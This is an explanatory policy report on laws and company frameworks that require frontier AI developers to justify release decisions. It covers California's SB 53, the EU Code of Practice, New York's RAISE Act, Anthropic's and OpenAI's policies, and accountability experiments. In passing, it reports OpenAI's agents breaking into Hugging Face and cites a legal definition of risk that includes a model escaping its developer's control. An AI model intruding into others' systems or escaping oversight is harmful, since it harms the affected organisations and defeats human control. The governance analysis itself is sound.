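# Mandatory public justification of frontier AI releases and its effects on developers

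## What it means to justify a release decision in public

Mandatory public justification is regulation that requires a company building highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish an explanation of why it considers a new model safe enough to release. Existing rules cover part of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information by the time they deploy a new model, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice explain to a regulator, the EU AI Office, why they are going ahead with a release. Having to explain itself may make a company decide more carefully, or it may change only how carefully the company writes up its decisions. No known study measures which happens at AI companies, so the evidence has to come from company documents, experiments and regulation in other fields, and reasoning about incentives.

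Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. The same model may run a chatbot, a programming assistant and a tool for biologists, so a single release can affect many people. Some of these models' abilities are dangerous if misused. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

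### What a developer decides, and what it writes down

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available outside the company. The developer can release the model gradually, admit only approved users, or host it on its own servers so that customers can use it without holding a copy. If it judges the risk too high, it can add safeguards and test again, stop the release, or withdraw a model that is already on the market. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review these options in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The term doesn't cover use by the company's own staff, although Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use.

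Many developers keep a standing document, generally called a frontier AI framework, on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists recurring elements, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and internal and external oversight. Legislators have since built on these voluntary documents; *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. Companies can still rewrite their frameworks.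 Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too.

Unlike a framework, which is general, a system card covers one model. The developer publishes it with the model to report its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Signatories of the European code give the EU AI Office a risk report called a Model Report. These names overlap in practice. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, the transparency report and the Model Report are the same document. OpenAI adds that it publishes details of its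 assessments in system cards or similar reports at launch.

### Who takes the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes in unusual detail how the company reaches its decisions. The central document is a Risk Report covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate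 oversight body.

Anthropic may want to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the trust in addition to those two signatures.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is launching a model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a smaller upgrade, the company's full account of why the benefits justify the risks may come out months after customers have started using the model.

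According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final say or a right of veto. They also caution that a company's practice may differ from its documentation, so all these texts are direct evidence of the procedures companies have promised, but only indirect evidence of what they do.

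The specialists who draft the explanation and the executives who make the release decision are mostly different people. A duty to explain could therefore make the drafters more thorough without changing the chief executive's thinking.

### Facts, procedure and reasons

A developer can publish facts about its model, an account of the procedure it followed, or its reasons for releasing the model. An invented case shows how these differ. A company called Brockway has built a model that is good at biology and is about to sell access to it.

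Brockway could publish these facts about its new model. The model answers 61% of a set of difficult laboratory questions correctly, compared with 40% for the company's previous model. Outside testers tried 200 times to get past its safety filter and succeeded three times.

The developer could also describe its procedure. For example, it could say that staff tested the model for three weeks and gave two outside groups access for ten days, that the safety committee discussed the results on 4 March and recommended release, and that the chief executive agreed the next day.

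Brockway could instead give its reasons. It could say that it considers three successes in 200 tolerable because each took a trained biologist about a day and produced nothing beyond what a university textbook contains. It could add that it decided against waiting two months for a better filter because a rival already sells a model with the same skills and a weaker filter, and that it will withdraw the model if anyone obtains instructions for a dangerous pathogen from it.

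Only this statement of reasons is a public justification. The test results are disclosure, and they don't determine the decision, because a more cautious company with the same three failures could have waited for the better filter. A reader can use the account of the procedure to check whether Brockway kept to its own rules, but a committee can follow every rule and still choose badly. Once the reasons are published, a biologist can dispute the comparison with the textbook, and anyone can ask a year later why the model is still on sale. Reasons are weaker than test results in one respect, because readers can't tell from the published text whether Brockway wrote them after the chief executive had already decided.

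Anthropic's policy similarly separates "factual information" from "risk analyses". Under the first, the company promises to report its tests, its safeguards and the threats it considered. Under the second, it promises to give its reasoning, including whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI promises to document a justification for accepting a model's risks, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, but it does not promise to publish the justification.

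For Ziosi and colleagues, justifying a deployment decision means documenting and validating the reasoning behind it, which in safety-critical industries often includes showing that the company could not reasonably have reduced the risk further before release. Brockway would struggle to meet that standard because it knew a better filter was two months away. A safety case is a more formal kind of justification. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Some AI developers have begun to use safety cases for specific risks. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of relying on them because no safety case can rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and a well-made argument may create a false sense of safety.

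### GPT-2, a justification without a duty

AI companies justified release decisions in public before any law required it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and held back the full version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, explained that people could use such a model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers objected that the company had exaggerated the danger, and that they could not check its claims without the full model.

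OpenAI gave a reason specific enough to dispute and a date for revisiting it, which is more than a list of test results would have offered. But it was explaining why it withheld a model, while the current debate is mostly about the reasons for releasing one. OpenAI also acted voluntarily, so the episode cannot show what a legal duty would add.

### From a legal duty to a different decision

A duty to explain could change a company's behaviour in five steps. These steps are inferred from how such duties are supposed to work, and no known study has traced all five at an AI developer.

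1. The people who decide expect to have to explain. They need to know this before they make up their minds. If Brockway's chief executive fixes the launch date first and then hands the writing to the legal department, the duty comes too late.
2. They examine the decision differently. They might ask for a missing test, or look for the objection that a hostile expert would raise. Psychologists study this step in experiments on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others.
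3. The company publishes the explanation, and leaves enough in it for a reader to follow the argument.
4. Someone competent reads it, with the knowledge to tell a sound argument from a smooth one.
5. A consequence follows that matters next time. A regulator may open an inquiry, a large customer may hesitate, or the company's own engineers may protest. Whatever it is, the executives have to remember it when the next model is ready.

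The early steps take place before any outsider reads the justification, so a duty to publish one can change a decision even if the document goes unnoticed. This effect is unlikely to last. Executives who repeatedly find that nobody reads their explanations will stop expecting to answer for them, and the first step will fail.

Some evidence on the early steps comes from Anthropic, which publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It describes the roadmap as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and says its policy has succeeded in creating this kind of pressure in the past. This supports the route only modestly, because Anthropic is assessing its own policy and the roadmap sets goals for future work rather than explaining a release.

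For the fourth step, Anthropic has arranged some readers of its own, sharing the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. It also commits to an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any other report, though that review may stay private. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but the board and the trust can consider the report before the review is complete. The review may therefore influence the next decision more than the current one. Readers who have only the public documents are less able to evaluate a decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments in the frameworks make it difficult to predict what a company will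 decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

Even if every step works to some degree, a legal duty to justify releases may change the decision or only the paperwork. Suppose that Brockway, without the duty, would have opened its model to all customers on 10 March. If it still opens the model on that day, to the same customers and with the same filter, but adds forty pages of argument, only the paperwork has changed. The law affects the decision if someone drafting those pages notices that ten days was too short for the outside testers, and Brockway postpones the launch or admits only approved laboratories at first. In an intermediate case, the executives look harder, find nothing wrong and launch on 10 March after all. They have decided more carefully, but an outsider who sees only the launch and the document cannot know this.

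Better evidence of whether a duty to explain changes a company's decisions would have to come from inside the company, in dated drafts, rejected options, and changes to the safeguards between the first review and the launch. Failing that, researchers could compare similar releases with and without such a duty. The public record of a single release rarely settles the question. OpenAI tied the release of Astra to stronger safeguards and explained why in public. But its *Preparedness Framework* already committed it to holding back models with dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, so it would have needed strong safeguards for Astra whether or not it explained them. However, that framework is itself a published promise, and the prospect of answering for it in public may have influenced OpenAI's decisions well before the launch.

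## What the law requires developers to explain, and to whom

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their rules for handling catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to explain why they decided to release the model, but the final law does not. The European Union's Code of Practice does require this explanation, but developers give it to a regulator and need not publish it.

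SB 53 followed a failed attempt to regulate release decisions directly. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then turned to transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, called the new bill a "light-touch approach" because it only required developers to explain their own safety standards, without prescribing any.

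### Who has to publish, and about which risks

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

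Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it. This includes giving access to a few approved customers, but not giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model.

The act is also limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Many serious harms fall outside this definition. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records a September 2025 hearing at which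 Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves and said that such a case "may or may not" come under the bill. A single death does not meet the enacted definition, so the act does not require a developer to explain publicly how it weighed that danger.

### The framework, and reasons for changing it

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft. One of the ten is how the company reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

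This description covers the company's general procedure rather than any particular model. Brockway, the invented company with the biology model, could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that a safety committee examines the test results and advises the chief executive. The July version of the bill required a description "in specific detail", but the enacted text only requires the company to describe its approach.

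SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the commitments it makes there are legally binding. If Brockway promised in its framework to publish its reasons for every release, it would break the law by not publishing them. But SB 53 doesn't require Brockway to make that promise.

The act requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. It doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain, so a single sentence about new scientific evidence might be enough.

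The 30-day period also weakens the duty. Suppose Brockway's framework forbids the release of any model whose filter outside testers have beaten more than twice. The company raises the limit to five on 1 March and, on 10 March, releases a model whose filter testers have beaten three times. The law appears to let it wait until the end of the month to publish the new limit and the reason for it. Customers would have been using the model for three weeks by then. Still, this provision comes closer to public justification than any other in SB 53, because a framework change can decide which releases are possible, and the people who make the change know they will have to defend it.

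### What comes out with the model

By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. For a smaller developer the report can be very short. It gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of

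- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model,
- the results of those assessments,
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and
- the other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

The last item may cover part of the decision to deploy. If a company's framework provides for a review before each deployment, the report should mention that the review took place, but it need not include the reviewers' conclusions or reasons.

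As a large developer, Brockway would have to summarise its tests of the model and the filter and disclose the role of the outside testers. It could leave out why it found three successes in 200 attempts tolerable, that a better filter was two months away, and that it had chosen not to wait because a rival was already selling a similar model. The California Legislature encourages developers to match or exceed their industry's best practice in these disclosures, but expressly leaves this optional.

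SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban applies to reasons a company volunteers. If Brockway wrote that its model gave attackers nothing beyond what a university textbook contains, and its own biologists had told it otherwise, the statement could break the law. Its remark about the rival is harder to classify, because a statement about commercial motive is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. The ban can make published justifications more reliable, but a company that publishes none avoids this legal risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend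 saying less.

### The reasons that California dropped

Until September 2025, the bill required developers to give reasons for some deployments. Under the 8 July version, a developer whose deployment would pose a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for deploying the model, how it reached that decision, and any limitations in the assessments behind the decision. It could have reused an earlier explanation if its rationale had not materially changed.

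That version was weak because the duty would have applied only to a company that accepted that its new product carried a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass death or enormous damage. At the time, the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Few companies would admit such a risk in a product they were about to sell, and a company that denied it would not have had to give any reasons.

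The mid-July amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seem to have solved the problem. The marked-up text apparently removes the condition about catastrophic risk and keeps the rest of the clause, so large developers would have had to explain their reasoning for every new model. The amendments also required them to explain why the information they had gathered led to their reported results. The committee approved the amended bill with no votes against. For a few weeks, California had a bill that would have mandated public justification in the full sense, covering both the conclusions about risk and the decision to release.

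Both requirements were gone by 5 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that legislators amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so they must have removed the clause on one of the two September dates. They had already begun to narrow the bill by 2 September. The July amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but the California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives it as $500 million.

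The record gives no reason for removing this clause. When the bill returned to the committee on 11 September, a new analysis with the same title as the earlier one, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It listed more than a dozen changes, including the removal of a plan for independent audits from 2030. The listed change closest to the missing clause was "simplifying disclosure requirements". The analysis repeated a passage from Bommasani and colleagues saying that transparency about safety cases clarifies how developers justify their decisions, although the bill no longer required anyone to publish such a justification.

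Nobody at the hearing mentioned that companies would no longer have to give their reasons for a release. Wiener told the committee that safety disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified", according to the CalMatters transcript. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, attributed the last round of amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

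Confidentiality is a plausible motive for dropping the clause. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail in the frameworks and for the change to summaries in transparency reports. Those thanks appeared under a heading about trade secrets and sensitive information. The letter doesn't mention the clause, though, and the groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

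Journalists had little success finding out more. For the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Jason Winshell asked Wiener about the late amendments soon after the bill passed. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with the senator or his staff. It is hard to establish who asked for a change because the legislature publishes no online record of such requests. Winshell was mainly investigating the whistleblower provisions, so the responses he received don't show that anyone was hiding the history of the reasoning clause.

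The September amendments also moved some information out of public view. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The enacted law instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

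Anthropic supported the narrower bill. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, the company wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish their reasoning about the risks and benefits of a release, which Anthropic promises to do in its own policy.

### Europe's reasons go to a regulator

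The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Measure 7.2 of that chapter deals with the reasons for going ahead. In its Model Report, a signatory must

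- justify in detail why the systemic risks from the model are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed,
- set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and
- describe how it made the decision, including whether advice from outside informed it.

This is more than the California bill required even in July 2025. It covered the reasoning, process and limits of the assessments, but it did not make a company commit to conditions under which its argument would fail. With such conditions, readers can later hold the company to its justification. For example, Brockway might write that its case depends on each attack taking a trained biologist about a day. If someone then published a method that took ten minutes, the AI Office could ask why the model was still on sale, and Brockway could not easily reply that the risk had always been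 acceptable.

Signatories send the Model Report to the AI Office. Measure 10.2, on public transparency, requires much less. Signatories must publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not include the justification under Measure 7.2. Signatories can also remove sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

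The public is therefore entitled to much the same summaries of results and safeguards on both sides of the Atlantic. The difference is inside the company, where a chief executive planning a European launch under the code knows that officials will receive a written argument for the decision and can expect questions about it. That may be enough to make the executive examine the evidence more carefully beforehand. But a biologist outside the AI Office who could refute the comparison with the textbook may never learn that Brockway made it. The quality of scrutiny under the code therefore depends heavily on the expertise and persistence of that one office.

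### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 differed from SB 53 in several ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July comparison that the New York bill required independent audits, which SB 53 then did not, but no transparency report for each model.

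Governor Kathy Hochul then sent lawmakers a draft that replaced the whole bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53, according to City & State New York reporting cited by the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political action committee with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had lobbied her to align the two laws. The bill's sponsors resisted a complete rewrite and preserved some stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

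New York's amended act probably adds no duty to publish the reasons for a release, because it copies California's list of disclosures, which doesn't include one. If the reasoning clause had survived California's amendments of September 2025, Hochul's office might well have borrowed it later that year.

### OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing for major deployments, its evaluations of each tracked category of dangerous capability, and its reasoning for the deployment decision. It reserved the right to summarise or redact some of this information. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, made this commitment voluntarily three months before the July version of SB 53 proposed to require the same disclosures.

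OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company only to documenting a justification, not to publishing it. This doesn't contradict the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers what OpenAI tells the public about major launches, while the later document covers the records it keeps for compliance. But the two may differ in legal force. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework. If the *Preparedness Framework* counts as part of that framework, OpenAI breaks the law when it launches a major model without publishing its reasoning. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts, the promise to publish is voluntary and OpenAI can drop it.

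OpenAI could also change or drop the promise. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and no law requires it to keep the sentence about its reasoning in a new version. If the framework falls under SB 53, deleting the sentence would arguably be a material modification, and OpenAI would have to publish a justification for the deletion.

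### Attempts to displace the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. The San Francisco Public Press reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against what the order called a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. The order directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to deny noncompliant states money for high-speed internet in underserved communities.

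An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To block one, the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it with a federal law. As of early October 2026, neither is known to have happened to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Even some supporters of SB 53 would prefer a national rule. Anthropic wrote in its letter that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". Wiener told the September hearing that he agreed in principle but did not expect Congress to act soon, because it had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

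SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. For reports of safety incidents, the act also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of California's. It does not allow this for the framework or the transparency report.

If the administration succeeded, Americans would lose guaranteed access to test summaries and to the justifications for framework changes. They already have no right under SB 53 to read why a company released a model, and probably none under the RAISE Act. Companies that have signed the European code would still have to give the AI Office their reasons for releasing a model.

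The table shows who must explain what, and to whom. The July 2025 row describes what seems to be the committee's amended version of the Californian clause, which never became law.

| Rule | Content owed | Recipient | Timing | Reasons for release required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | The large developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk review in the decision to deploy | Public | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | No, only the procedure |
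| SB 53, change to a framework | The modified framework and a justification for the change | Public | Within 30 days of a material change | No, only reasons for the change |
| SB 53, transparency report | Basic facts; from large developers also summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluation and other steps under the framework | Public | By deployment | No |
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments by large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
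| SB 53, version of July 2025 (not enacted) | Reasoning for deployment, decision process and limits of the assessments | Public | By deployment | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.2 | Detailed justification, conditions under which it would fail, and how the company decided | AI Office | In the Model Report, by the time the model goes on the market | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | Summarised framework and Model Report, with high-level results and safeguards | Public, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | No fixed date | No |
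| RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosures largely modelled on SB 53 | Public and state authorities | From 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version (company promise) | Scope of testing, capability evaluations and reasoning for the deployment decision | Public | With major deployments | Yes, by the company's own promise |

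## When having to explain a decision makes it more careful

People who expect to explain a decision sometimes examine it more critically, but only under fairly specific conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the main experiments, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. To make developers more careful, a duty to justify AI releases would therefore have to resemble the conditions that improved judgement in the experiments. The participants in those experiments were students, volunteer forecasters, regulators and lawyers. No known experiment has studied executives deciding whether to release an AI model.

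In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) describe accountability as a state of mind. A formal duty affects people's thinking only if they believe that an audience they care about may judge them and that rewards or penalties may follow.

### The conditions for self-critical thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments up to that time. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that

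- has views they don't know,
- is reasonably well informed,
- is interested in accuracy,
- is interested in how they reach the decision rather than in a particular result, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

To explain these conditions, Tetlock assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has already decided can collect arguments for the decision, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Someone who knows what the audience favours can adopt that view, which is called the acceptability heuristic. People who can do neither have an incentive to look for flaws in their own reasoning before the audience finds them, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

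The remaining conditions concern the audience. If nobody reading Brockway's justification knew any biology, the company's executives could get by with a confident tone. An audience can also reward the wrong thing. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that forecasters who had to answer to people who rewarded funny explanations would work on their jokes instead of their forecasts. The audience's legitimacy matters too, because people tend to react badly to supervision that treats them as lazy or incompetent, according to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

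Other researchers list fewer conditions. Hall and colleagues single out timing and not knowing the audience's views as key conditions in the 1999 review. Accountable Governance, a research project on public-sector accountability, examines whether people expect to answer for their decisions, whether they consider having to do so legitimate, and whether the audience has enough expertise to judge them.

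### Pre-emptive self-criticism in experiments

In a 1983 experiment on pre-emptive self-criticism, Tetlock asked participants to write down their thoughts on political controversies. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify themselves to someone. Those who expected to justify themselves but did not know the other person's views thought about the issues in more complex ways.

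Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, extended this design and also tested the effect of timing. They asked 325 people about racial quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants confidentiality and told the rest to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. They described this other participant as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the people in the study wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and the other half did so afterwards.

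The researchers then scored the written thoughts for what they called integrative complexity, on a scale that ran up to 7. A participant who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing innocent people scored 3, for seeing two sides without connecting them. One who weighed the interests of victims and criminals, and supported execution only for especially vicious crimes and when guilt was certain, scored 5. At Brockway, "our rival already sells a model like this" would score low as an argument for release. A higher-scoring argument would weigh the added risk against the benefits and explain what finding would change the answer.

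As the researchers had predicted, people's thinking was most complex when they did not know the listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they stated their opinions, so early notice alone was not enough, and they also needed to think before committing themselves.

However, complex thinking is not necessarily correct. An executive can describe both sides of a question at length and still choose badly. Two of Tetlock's other experiments are more informative because they tested for recognisable errors.

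In the earlier experiment, also from 1983, 72 participants acted as jurors in a murder case. Tetlock varied the order in which they read the evidence. The order has no bearing on whether a suspect is guilty, but jurors who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not make this error. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the improvement to jurors paying attention to all the evidence and revising their first impressions when later evidence contradicted them. Jurors who learned that they would have to justify their verdict only after reading the evidence still gave the early evidence too much weight. By then they had formed an impression, and expecting to defend it did not undo this.

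The same problem could arise at Brockway. Suppose the company's own tests in January suggest that its new model is harmless, but outside testers get past the model's filter in February. If the result carries over, expecting since January to defend its conclusion would make the safety team take the February tests more seriously. If the team only learns in March that it must do so, when someone asks it to draft the system card, it may already have explained the failures away.

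The other experiment, which Tetlock and Kim published in 1987, measured overconfidence. Participants saw some of a stranger's answers to a personality test and predicted the rest. They were overconfident if, for example, they felt 90% sure of their predictions but got only 70% right. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their impressions predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. This is the most relevant of Tetlock's early results for AI releases, because a developer has to judge both whether its safeguards work and how confident to be in that judgment.

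### More careful or merely more cautious

Accountability can also make people think harder about the wrong things. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, cites experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information of little value, and others in which they became more averse to risk or ambiguity. An executive who expects criticism from every side may give a far-fetched objection the same attention as a serious one.

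Tetlock and Mellers also explain why greater caution is not the same as better judgement. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. The analyst who raises it most readily will miss the fewest weapons programmes and accuse the most innocent countries. Pressure from superiors can push an analyst towards either kind of mistake without making them better at telling which countries are building weapons.

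If a duty to explain AI releases only makes executives nervous, they will delay dangerous and harmless models alike. The delays may be worthwhile for risks that could kill many people, but the executives will be no better at recognising which models are dangerous. Fewer releases would therefore be weak evidence that companies were deciding more carefully. It would be stronger evidence if they held back the models that later proved easy to misuse and released the others on time.

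### Judging the method or the result

People may have to answer for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Until about ten years ago, most experimental psychologists favoured process accountability.

People often keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, although that money is gone whatever they do next. A 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw examined this tendency. Patil and colleagues cite it as evidence that process accountability, which means having to answer for how a decision was made, reduces the tendency. Chang and colleagues cite it for the finding that outcome accountability, which means having to answer for the results, strengthens it. A plausible explanation is that people who must answer for results still hope to turn the failure into a success, while those who must answer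 for their method can abandon the project and defend this as the sensible choice.

An AI developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model faces a similar temptation when safety tests go badly. Executives have a reason to continue if the board asks only whether the model made money. When the board instead asks how they weighed the tests, they can recommend stopping without having to present the whole project as a success.

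Chang and colleagues doubted that findings like these would hold outside the laboratory. Most of the earlier studies lasted a single session and used tasks whose right answers the experimenters knew. Chang's team therefore used a forecasting tournament that ran for ten months from August 2014, with 1,850 participants and 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

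All 1,850 forecasters took a 90-minute course on good forecasting, then the researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of accountability. They judged one group only on accuracy. They judged another on process, telling its members that the quality of their explanations counted, not the accuracy of their forecasts. They judged a hybrid group on both. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, about eleven on average, who rated each written explanation. The other half came from signs of effort that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included.

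The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.277, the hybrid group's 0.297 and the process group's 0.330. The process group's error was about a fifth larger than the outcome group's. The gap widened over time, more clearly over the life of single questions than from earlier questions to later ones.

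The process group's explanations helped other forecasters improve their predictions more than the outcome group's did. The researchers suggest that people who have to defend their reasoning put into words what they would otherwise leave unsaid.

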